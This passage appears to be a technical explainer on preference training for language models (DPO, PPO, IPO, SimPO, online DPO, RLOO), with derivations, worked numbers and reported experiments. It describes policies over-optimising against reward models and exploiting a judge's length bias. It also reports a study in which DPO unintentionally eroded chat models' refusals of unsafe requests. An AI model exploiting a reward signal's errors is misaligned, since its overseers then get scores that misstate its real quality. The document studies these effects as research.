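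Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the optimal policy to make the preferred response more probable than the other one. The optimal policy doesn't always do this. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a true reward gap of 0.5, it multiplies the odds in favour of the preferred response by $e^5$, or about 150. If the other response is 1,000 times more probable than the preferred one under the reference model, it is still about seven times more probable under the optimal policy.

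This looks like a property of the optimum that DPO and PPO share, not a gap in the derivation. Substituting the policy for the reward is valid whichever response ends up more probable, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect PPO run would reach the same policy. Their result is still a useful warning about weak reference models. DPO's loss on a pair can fall well below its starting value while the policy still favours the response that labellers rejected.

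### Why no critic remains

PPO uses its critic to reduce the noise that comes from learning on sampled responses. DPO doesn't sample responses during training. Its loss is a differentiable function of the probabilities that the policy gives to fixed text, so backpropagation computes the exact gradient for each pair, as in supervised fine-tuning. Some noise remains because each batch contains only some of the pairs, but a critic wouldn't reduce it.

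The derivation does include the quantity that a critic estimates, as $\beta \log Z(x)$. This term is the best policy's expected reward on the prompt, after KL penalties, which a perfect critic for that policy would predict before the first token. Rafailov and colleagues point out that subtracting it from the reward leaves the optimum unchanged but can greatly reduce the variance of a policy gradient. Developers using PPO have to train a critic to estimate it or find a substitute that takes less compute, such as the reward of one human-written response. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, so the term is the same for both and cancels.

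A critic also makes a prediction at every later token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed where those predictions go. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the best expected score from a partial response onwards, after KL penalties. For the optimal policy, each token satisfies

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side has the form of PPO's one-step surprise $\delta_t$ without a discount, calculated with a perfect critic. Here $r_t$ leaves out the token's own KL penalty. When we sum over all the tokens of a response, the intermediate values cancel in pairs, leaving the total reward minus the value of the prompt. That value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels when we subtract one response's sum from the other's.

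So at the optimum, the policy's own probabilities carry the token-by-token information that PPO gets from its critic. But training constrains only the total for each response, and comparing two whole responses doesn't show which tokens made the difference. The 2024 paper reports that DPO still does some credit assignment.

### The gradient, term by term

The gradient of DPO's loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat{r}_\theta(x,y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}} \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

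Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, which cancels the minus sign at the front. Each step therefore adds $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which makes the preferred response more probable, and subtracts $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$, which makes the other response less probable. The factor $\beta$ scales the whole step.

The weight is the probability, under the current implicit reward, that labellers preferred $y_l$. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward of $y_l$ is much higher than that of the preferred response, and close to 0 when it is much lower. In policy-gradient terms, every token of the preferred response has an advantage of $\beta$ times the weight, and every token of $y_l$ has the negative of that. Unlike in a real policy gradient, neither response needs to have come from the current policy.

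Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and partway through training the log-ratio is +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the other. The policy now makes the preferred response about 7.4 times as probable as the reference model does, and the other about one twentieth as probable. If each response has 200 tokens, this takes an average change of only 1% to 1.5% in the probability of each token.

The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the margin is 0.5. The modelled probability that labellers prefer the first response is $\sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, the loss is $-\log 0.62 = 0.47$, and the weight is $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$. The table compares this pair with three others at the same $\beta$.

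| Pair | Log-ratio, preferred | Log-ratio, other | Margin | Modelled preference | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Worked example | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Same log-ratios, swapped | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Wide correct margin | +20 | −30 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Every run starts in the first row because the policy begins as a copy of the reference model and its log-ratios are therefore all zero. The loss depends only on the margin, so log-ratios of 0 and −5 give the same loss as +2 and −3.

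The weight matters a great deal. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one without the weight. A log-probability has no lower limit, so this loss can be reduced indefinitely by making the rejected response less probable. Given Reddit posts to summarise, the resulting model produced long strings of the word "when".

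Around the same time, other researchers found different ways to stop pushing the two responses' probabilities apart. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SLiC-HF, whose ranking loss becomes zero once the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the other's by a fixed amount. SLiC-HF compares the policy's raw probabilities, without a reference model, and adds a separate term to keep good responses probable. DPO's weight instead shrinks gradually, and its form follows from the KL-penalised objective.

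### What a DPO run needs

The data are triples: a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. PPO also needs a set of prompts for the policy to answer during training, and DPO doesn't. The models are the policy and the reference model. A run goes as follows:

1. Choose the reference model. Ideally this is the supervised model that wrote the responses in the dataset. If it isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune a model on the preferred responses first, so that the reference model gives reasonable probabilities to text like that in the dataset.
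2. Copy the reference model to create the policy.
3. For a batch of pairs, add up each response's token log-probabilities under both models.
4. Subtract the reference totals from the policy's totals, multiply by $\beta$, and compute the loss from the margins.
5. Take a gradient step on the policy, and repeat from step 3 with the next batch.

The loss takes a few lines of code. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ for most tasks and 0.5 for summarisation, with 64 pairs per batch. They raised the learning rate gradually to $10^{-6}$ over the first 150 steps.

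According to Lambert, such low learning rates surprised people and were among the things others had to discover before DPO worked well for them. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to reproduce PPO-based training in the open. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that it took until about the autumn to find the right data and settings. Zephyr-Beta, Tülu 2 and other models released that season then led to much more work on DPO.

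### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks: writing positive film reviews, summarising Reddit posts and answering questions in a dialogue.

The film-review experiment was the cleanest test, because a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Each prompt was the first two to eight tokens of an IMDb review. A fine-tuned GPT-2-large, with under a billion parameters, wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and the classifier's scores were used to label the six possible pairs for each prompt. The team then did 22 training runs with several methods, varying how far each run allowed the policy to move from the reference model. Every 100 steps, they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference model.

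A good method achieves a high reward at a low divergence. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence. It even beat versions of PPO that had access to the classifier itself, one of them with extra tuning, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain PPO's lower reward. PPO was worse at optimising the objective in these runs. However, the labels always followed the classifier's scores, which suited DPO, whereas human labellers disagree with each other and make mistakes.

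For summarisation, DPO and PPO started from the same fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model and used preferences from human labellers. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the policy always picks its most probable next token, DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. At higher temperatures, which make sampling more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less. DPO achieved these results with very little tuning of $\beta$.

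Four points is a small gap for an automated judge, so the human comparison is stronger evidence. Volunteers, mostly Stanford students with technical backgrounds, preferred DPO's summaries at temperature 0.25 to PPO's at temperature 0 in 58% of 272 judgments. If those judgments were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 52% to 64%, but it should be somewhat wider because two people judged most of the pairs.

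In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary and 47% when it didn't. Rafailov and colleagues used the concise version for their main results because it matched human judgments better overall.

They also tested the summarisation models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any further training. DPO's summaries beat the ones that came with the articles 36% of the time at temperature 0 and 31% at temperature 0.25, compared with 26% and 23% for PPO. Neither model did well on the new task, but DPO still did better than PPO, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts, which might have helped it transfer.

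The dialogue experiment provides little evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers beat the dataset's preferred ones, again with GPT-4 as judge. For PPO, they downloaded a model that someone else had trained, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the original Pythia-2.8B. As a stand-in for PPO, they instead sampled 128 answers per question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well or better with a single answer per question.

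(GPT-4's judgments could be odd here. Asked what 7 plus 2 is, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred answer was 11, and GPT-4 chose it as the accurate one.)

The comparison with PPO used only short texts (film reviews and summaries) and models of at most 6 billion parameters. It still established DPO as a serious and much simpler alternative, although later comparisons with better-tuned PPO were less favourable to DPO.

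## What does DPO lose by learning from fixed pairs?

DPO's loss covers only the responses in its dataset, so the probabilities of all other responses can change a great deal without affecting the loss. PPO can correct such changes during training because the policy keeps writing new responses and the reward model keeps scoring them. Most of DPO's known weaknesses follow from its lack of this correction.

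### Preferred responses can become less likely

DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between the two responses' log-ratios. The loss can therefore fall even when both log-ratios fall, as long as the rejected response's falls further. The probability that both responses lose then goes to responses outside the pair.

Suppose a policy can answer a question with Yes, No or Never, and the data prefer No to Never. With $\beta = 0.1$, the two possible results of training in this table have the same loss:

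| | Yes | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | No ÷ Never | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.5% | 70.5% | 26.0% | 2.7 | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 3.5% | 91.9% | 4.6% | 20 | 0.60 |
| Displaced result | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% | 20 | 0.60 |

A network can easily reach the displaced result because it doesn't store a separate probability for each token. It scores each token by multiplying a vector for the context by a vector for the token, and a higher score means a higher probability. Suppose one coordinate measures how negative an answer is, and its value is −1 for Yes, 1 for No and 2 for Never. To favour No over Never, training lowers this coordinate in the context's vector. Lowering it by 2 subtracts 2 from No's score and 4 from Never's, but adds 2 to Yes's. These changes turn the top row of the table into the bottom one.

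Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect likelihood displacement. They asked language models to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement. After supervised training on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. When No was the preferred token and Never the rejected one, the probability of No in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and Yes was among the tokens that gained most. When Yes was preferred and No rejected, the probability of Yes in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained were mainly other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

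Their safety experiment, which aimed to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, had a more worrying result. For each model, they sampled two of its own responses to each request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. Both models already refused often, so for over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. Although no pair favored compliance over refusal, after DPO Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

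Razin and colleagues trace the effect to pairs that look alike to the network. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the context vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Their similarity score, CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+ \cdot H^- - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

Computing the score takes one pass over a dataset. When the team trained models on sets of 512 pairs, higher-scoring sets always lowered the preferred responses' probabilities more, and low-scoring sets raised them. An alternative measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, was a poor predictor of these changes.

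Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again when more were kept, so the filter has to discard at least 85% of the pairs. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the preferred response's probability, also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

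In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained DPO on translation and summarisation data. Adding pairs whose two responses were nearly equal in quality made the results worse at almost every distance from the reference model. They replaced the Bradley-Terry model with one that assigns a probability to ties, so that the loss pushes the margin of a tied pair towards zero. With this change, adding the pairs no longer made the results worse, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model.

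Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has improved many models' general performance, and they infer that displacement is often harmless in that setting. Another wording of a helpful answer is usually just as good, but the alternative to a refusal may be instructions for making a weapon.

### PPO against DPO after 2023

In the example above, the policy would soon sample Yes during PPO training. A good reward model would give Yes a low score, and the update would make it less likely. If this correction matters in practice, PPO should do better than DPO on the same preferences, which would contradict the 2023 results.

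Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, reran the comparison with a more carefully tuned PPO. They first proved that any policy PPO could find by maximising a learned reward also minimises DPO's loss, but that PPO could not find every policy that minimises DPO's loss. The earlier example with responses A, B and C illustrates why. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that response was missing from the data.

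They then trained Llama-2-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and prioritized safety. They measured helpfulness relative to a model that the dataset's creators released.

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO from that model | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
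| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO with new responses, after four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO from the general model | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after supervised training on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Bringing the model closer to the data improved DPO's results. Repeatedly sampling new responses from the policy and labeling them with a reward model improved its safety the most. DPO was then as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

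The difference was larger on programming problems, where test cases supplied the reward. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the team drew 1,000 programs per problem from a 34-billion-parameter model and submitted ten. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems and the supervised model solved 15.2%. DPO with new responses solved 3.2%, and ordinary DPO solved none because its model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. The zero score suggests that training broke down, so it is probably better evidence of DPO's fragility than of how well DPO can do on code.

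PPO was fragile too. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming dataset, a basic version with batches of 64 solved 18.0%, compared with 38.6% for the supervised model. Rescaling the advantages, using much larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised PPO's score to 44.4%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO did slightly worse than the supervised model even after tuning (29.4% against 30.0%). The 2023 comparisons may well have understated PPO's performance because they lacked such tuning.

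Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* and found a much smaller difference. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open chat model, and trained it separately with each method on five preference datasets. For each dataset, they used the same pairs to train DPO and PPO's reward model, and took PPO's prompts from that dataset too. PPO's average score across 11 benchmarks was higher than DPO's with every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

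The difference between PPO and DPO averaged 0.7 points but varied by skill. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, perhaps because its models more often wrote out their reasoning before answering. It scored 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came entirely from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, on which DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four datasets, the safety scores differed by less than a point.

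Better preference pairs improved results more than switching from DPO to PPO did. DPO averaged 61.0 when trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-written responses with separate AI ratings for each quality. PPO's best average on any of the other four datasets was 58.7.

### The same loss, online and offline

PPO and DPO differ in their losses, tuning and the models they need, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of fixed data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, kept everything else the same. They used the IPO loss for both online training, which learns from responses that the current policy generates, and offline training, which learns from a fixed dataset.

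A preference model with 11 billion parameters replaced human labellers and ranked the responses in four public datasets. The offline policy, with 770 million parameters, learned directly from those rankings. For online training, a second preference model learned from the same rankings, then compared the two responses in each pair sampled from the current policy. The first preference model also evaluated each policy.

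Online training achieved a higher win rate than offline training at most distances from the starting policy, and a higher peak on all four datasets. The peaks differed clearly for summarisation and helpfulness, and less for the other two datasets. The team had tuned the offline runs more, trying several learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting.

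Tang and colleagues then tried to close the gap between offline and online training. They recorded every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on the same responses and labels. It did little better than the earlier offline policy on three of the datasets, though it came close to the online policy on Chatbot Arena. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did not hurt performance, so the data only need to roughly track the policy as it changes.

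Training on better responses didn't help either. When the team used pairs from a fully trained online policy as the fixed dataset, the offline policy barely improved on its starting point. This is likely because the starting policy rarely generated anything like those responses, so a preference between two of them had little to do with what it did generate. Pairs from the starting policy itself worked better.

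The policies also learned different skills. Offline policies picked the winner of a pair in the dataset 60–70% of the time, while online policies were right less than half the time but wrote better responses. Learning to pick the better of two given responses is apparently a poor substitute for learning to write a good one. All these policies were small by today's standards, though the difference persisted when the team tried larger ones.

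### Why should sampling help?

PPO's reward model learns from the same pairs as DPO, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those pairs do. Sampling from the policy doesn't add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that both methods lead to the same policy, however few pairs there are, if training finds the exact optimum, the network can represent that optimum, and the reward models can express exactly the same rewards as the policies.

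Their explanation for the difference in practice is that judging is often easier than writing, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. A fairly simple rule may then explain the labellers' choices, and the reward model can learn it from few pairs. The rule can be simple even though the reward model is often as large as the policy. Reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple rule, while DPO searches the much larger set of policies that fit the pairs. The case Shi and colleagues constructed, in which the reward is easier to learn than the best policy, works the same way.

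Some of Tang and colleagues' results support this. Their separate preference models were right on about 70–90% of training pairs, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. But in the shuffling experiment, the offline policy fell behind even though a preference model had labelled every pair it was trained on. An accurate preference model therefore isn't enough. It also has to label the kind of response that the policy currently generates.

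Mathematics provides another test, because a program can check the answers and no judge has to be learned. If the difficulty of learning a judge explained the whole difference, offline DPO should match online DPO when the same program labels the pairs for both. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found offline DPO five points behind on one benchmark. Swamy and colleagues' explanation is therefore probably right about only part of the difference. They claim only that they found less evidence against it than against its rivals.

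### Over-optimisation without a reward model

A policy that trains for too long against a reward model starts to exploit the model's errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by using one reward model in place of human labellers and training others on its labels. When a policy was optimised too hard against one of the others, its score from the first model could fall.

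DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), as its title suggests, repeats the study for DPO, IPO and SLiC, with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Its experiments show consistent over-optimisation with all three. In Tang and colleagues' offline runs, too, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. (Their online runs followed the same pattern, with a higher peak.)

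One cause is that no finite margin between the implicit rewards minimizes the loss when each pair has only one label, as in most datasets. If 80% of labellers prefer the first response, the best margin is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the two log-ratios should then differ by 13.9, and the loss rises if they differ by more. But a single label amounts to a preference of 100%, so the loss keeps falling as the policy moves further from the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A developer therefore can't tell from the training loss when to stop, and has to sample responses at several points in training and judge them.

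DPO can also make responses longer. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a longer response needs less change per token to reach the same implicit reward. If training makes every token 1% more probable, the log-ratio rises by about 2 for a 200-token response and about 4 for a 400-token response. When labellers tend to prefer longer responses, the policy can fit many pairs by favouring longer ones.

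Sampling new responses doesn't fix this, since the judge may also score longer responses higher. Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses to everyday requests got longer during online training as the policy exploited their reward model's bias. To counter this, they divided the reward by length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

### Changing the loss: IPO and SimPO

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, gives the gap between the log-ratios a finite target:

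$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta} \right)^2 \right]$$

(Tang and colleagues print the target as $\beta/2$, but they also say that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which is true only of $1/(2\beta)$.)

With $\beta = 0.1$ the target is 5. The worked example in the account of DPO's gradient had log-ratios of +2 and −3, which are exactly 5 apart, so IPO leaves them unchanged, while DPO still pushes them apart with a weight of 0.38. For the pair with log-ratios of +20 and −30, IPO pulls the log-ratios closer together, while DPO still pushes them apart, though very weakly.

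This removes the incentive for an infinite margin, but evidently doesn't make up for fixed data. IPO still constrains only the gap, and Razin and colleagues again found likelihood displacement when they repeated their one-token and similarity experiments with it. The 2024 scaling study found over-optimisation with IPO, and Tang and colleagues used IPO throughout their comparison of online and offline training.

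SimPO (simple preference optimisation), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes the reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token. Writing $|y|$ for the number of tokens and $m$ for a margin that the developer chooses, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - m \right) \right]$$

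Two responses with the same average now get the same score, so extra length alone no longer raises the score. But averaging can create the opposite bias, because each token of a short response counts for more. Lanchantin and colleagues saw signs of this when they added a length-averaged supervised term to DPO.

SimPO needs only the policy in memory, but so does DPO if a team computes the reference probabilities beforehand, so SimPO's advantage is mostly convenience. But SimPO's loss has nothing tying the policy to its starting point, so developers have to rely on low learning rates and short training instead. SimPO also compares two fixed responses, as DPO does, and both can become less likely while its loss falls.

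### Bringing sampling back

Online DPO keeps DPO's loss but replaces the fixed pairs with pairs of the current policy's own responses. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses become a training pair. If a program checks the answers, any correct response can be paired with any incorrect one, and training skips prompts where all the responses are correct or all are incorrect. The updated policy then writes the next responses.

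The policy that writes the responses doesn't have to be completely up to date. Lanchantin and colleagues varied how many updates passed before they copied the latest weights to it. They never did this in the offline runs, so the fixed pairs came from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained on mathematics, where a program judged the responses, and separately on everyday requests to ChatGPT, where a reward model did. They also ran GRPO, which trains on all the sampled responses. They tested accuracy in mathematics on MATH-500 and NuminaMath, and the quality of general responses on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where GPT-4o was the judge.

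| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
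| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement on MATH-500 and about a quarter of it on AlpacaEval. This confirms Tang and colleagues' main finding with DPO's own loss and a model ten times as large. The results also agree with their observation that slightly old data do no harm. Waiting 100 updates did not measurably hurt performance in mathematics, though the team found that interval too unstable for everyday requests.

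Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. They differed by less than a point in mathematics, and each was ahead on one of the two general benchmarks, though online DPO was ahead on both when an older version of GPT-4 was the judge. The team didn't run PPO, but the result suggests that much of PPO's earlier advantage over DPO came from sampling new responses, and less from the critic or the form of the loss.

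It also weakens one of Xu and colleagues' conclusions. They found that DPO with new responses made models worse at programming, even though test cases were an almost perfect check on the programs. On mathematics problems with a similar kind of check, DPO with new responses worked well. Programming may be harder for DPO, or Xu and colleagues' procedure may have caused the decline. When the model failed to write a correct program, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, so the training data again included text that the policy hadn't written. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped prompts for which the model gave no correct response.

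Online DPO achieves these gains by giving up much of what DPO saved. It needs the same models in memory as RLOO or GRPO, and the policy has to generate text during training. It still avoids a critic, and each update uses only two responses per prompt, which saves memory compared with GRPO. But the policy has to generate all the candidates before the judge can pick two. When Lanchantin and colleagues used more of the candidates, by pairing every correct response with every incorrect one, the results hardly changed.

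Updating the sampling policy less often saves some time, because many responses can then be generated in parallel while training continues. Training can also be unstable. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, and had to adjust the optimiser to prevent it. In mathematics, they updated the reference model along with the sampling policy, because responses could shrink to almost nothing if the reference model stayed fixed.

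Comparisons from 2026 between DPO and GRPO don't all favour GRPO, the method that samples. *StatLLaMA* (2026), on a language model for statistics, reports 57.9% on school mathematics problems with DPO and 54.0–57.2% with three versions of GRPO, each trained from the same starting model. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the two for training a model that writes plans for another agent. The agent succeeded 21% of the time with DPO's plans and 18% with GRPO's, but the counts of unsolved instructions, 166 and 175, are close enough for chance to explain the difference.

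*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) gives a clearer reason to prefer fixed pairs. DPO was far more effective than GRPO at training models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters to answer from a supplied text even when it contradicted what they had learned before. The models rarely gave the text's answer before this training, so GRPO had few good responses to reinforce, whereas a fixed pair can contain a response that the policy would almost never write. The pairs probably worked here, unlike the high-quality ones in Tang and colleagues' experiment, because the task required little new skill. After DPO, the models still relied on nearly all of the attention heads that had mattered most for using the text before training.

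## How does RLOO replace the critic with other samples?

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples several responses to each prompt, and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. PPO trains a critic to predict the typical reward for a prompt, whereas RLOO estimates it from the policy's new samples each time. The rest of the training loop is much like PPO's.

### REINFORCE and the moving average

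REINFORCE is much older than language models. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name to a family of algorithms for networks with random outputs, and showed that their updates follow the gradient of the expected reward. For a language model, the update is the policy gradient with a baseline $b$:

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

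As before, $R$ is the reward with the KL penalty already subtracted. Ahmadian and colleagues start with a simple choice for $b$, the average of all rewards seen so far in training. This moving average takes almost no compute, but it is the same for every prompt.

Suppose half the prompts are easy and their responses get an average reward of 8, while responses to the other half average 2. The moving average settles near 5. A response that gets 7 on an easy prompt is worse than usual for such prompts, but its advantage is +2, so the update makes it more probable. A response that gets 3 on a hard prompt is better than usual, but its advantage is −2. These errors cancel over many samples, as they do for any baseline that doesn't depend on the sampled response, but they add noise to individual updates.

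### The leave-one-out estimator

The obvious fix is a separate baseline for each prompt. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, calculated it from the other samples. They trained a model to plan short tours of 20 cities (the travelling salesman problem), using several tours of the same map as one another's baselines. This method needed less data to reach the same performance. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020), in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement*, credit the formula to a 2016 paper by Mnih and Rezende.

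For a group of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to one prompt, with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (R_i - b_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x), \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

This estimate is unbiased. The policy samples the responses independently, so $b_i$, which depends only on the other responses, is independent of $y_i$. The expectation of the product is then the product of the expectations:

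$$\mathbb{E}\big[ b_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \big] = \mathbb{E}[b_i]\; \mathbb{E}\big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \big] = \mathbb{E}[b_i] \cdot 0 = 0$$

The second factor is zero because probabilities sum to one. The expected value of each of the $G$ terms is therefore the true gradient, and so is the expected value of their average. This holds even for $G = 2$, where the baseline is a single reward and may be far from the expected reward.

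The proof fails if a response's own reward enters its baseline, as it does when the baseline is the mean of the whole group, $\bar{R}$. Fortunately the damage is only a constant factor. The other rewards add up to $G\bar{R} - R_i$, so

$$R_i - b_i = R_i - \frac{G\bar{R} - R_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i - \bar{R})$$

Subtracting the group mean gives the same update, shrunk by a quarter at $G = 4$, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. (GRPO starts from $R_i - \bar{R}$ and then usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.)

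Suppose four attempts at a mathematics problem earn rewards of (1, 0, 0, 0), ignoring the KL penalty. The correct attempt has an advantage of 1, because the other three rewards average 0. Each wrong attempt has an advantage of −1/3, because the other three rewards average 1/3. The formula with the group mean gives the same values: 4/3 × 0.75 = 1 and 4/3 × (−0.25) = −1/3. Other outcomes give the following advantages.

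| Rewards | Each correct response | Each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | −1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1/3 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | – |

A rare success gets a large positive advantage, and a rare failure gets a large negative one. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, so when a response is wrong, training makes its sensible opening lines less likely along with the mistake.

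The baseline is noisy when the group is small. If the rewards for one prompt have variance $\sigma^2$, subtracting the prompt's true average reward would give advantages with variance $\sigma^2$, while RLOO's advantages have variance $\sigma^2 G/(G-1)$. That is twice as much at $G = 2$, a third more at $G = 4$ and 7% more at $G = 16$, so most of the benefit of a larger group comes from the first few extra responses.

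With a moving average, the variance is instead $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance between prompts. In the example with averages of 8 and 2, $\tau^2$ is 9. If $\sigma^2$ is 1, the advantages have a variance of 10 with the moving average and 1.33 with RLOO at $G = 4$. RLOO's advantages are noisier only if prompts differ so little in difficulty that $\tau^2$ is below $\sigma^2/(G-1)$.

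### Two responses, as in DPO

With two responses the estimate becomes

$$\hat{g} = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{2} \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x) \big)$$

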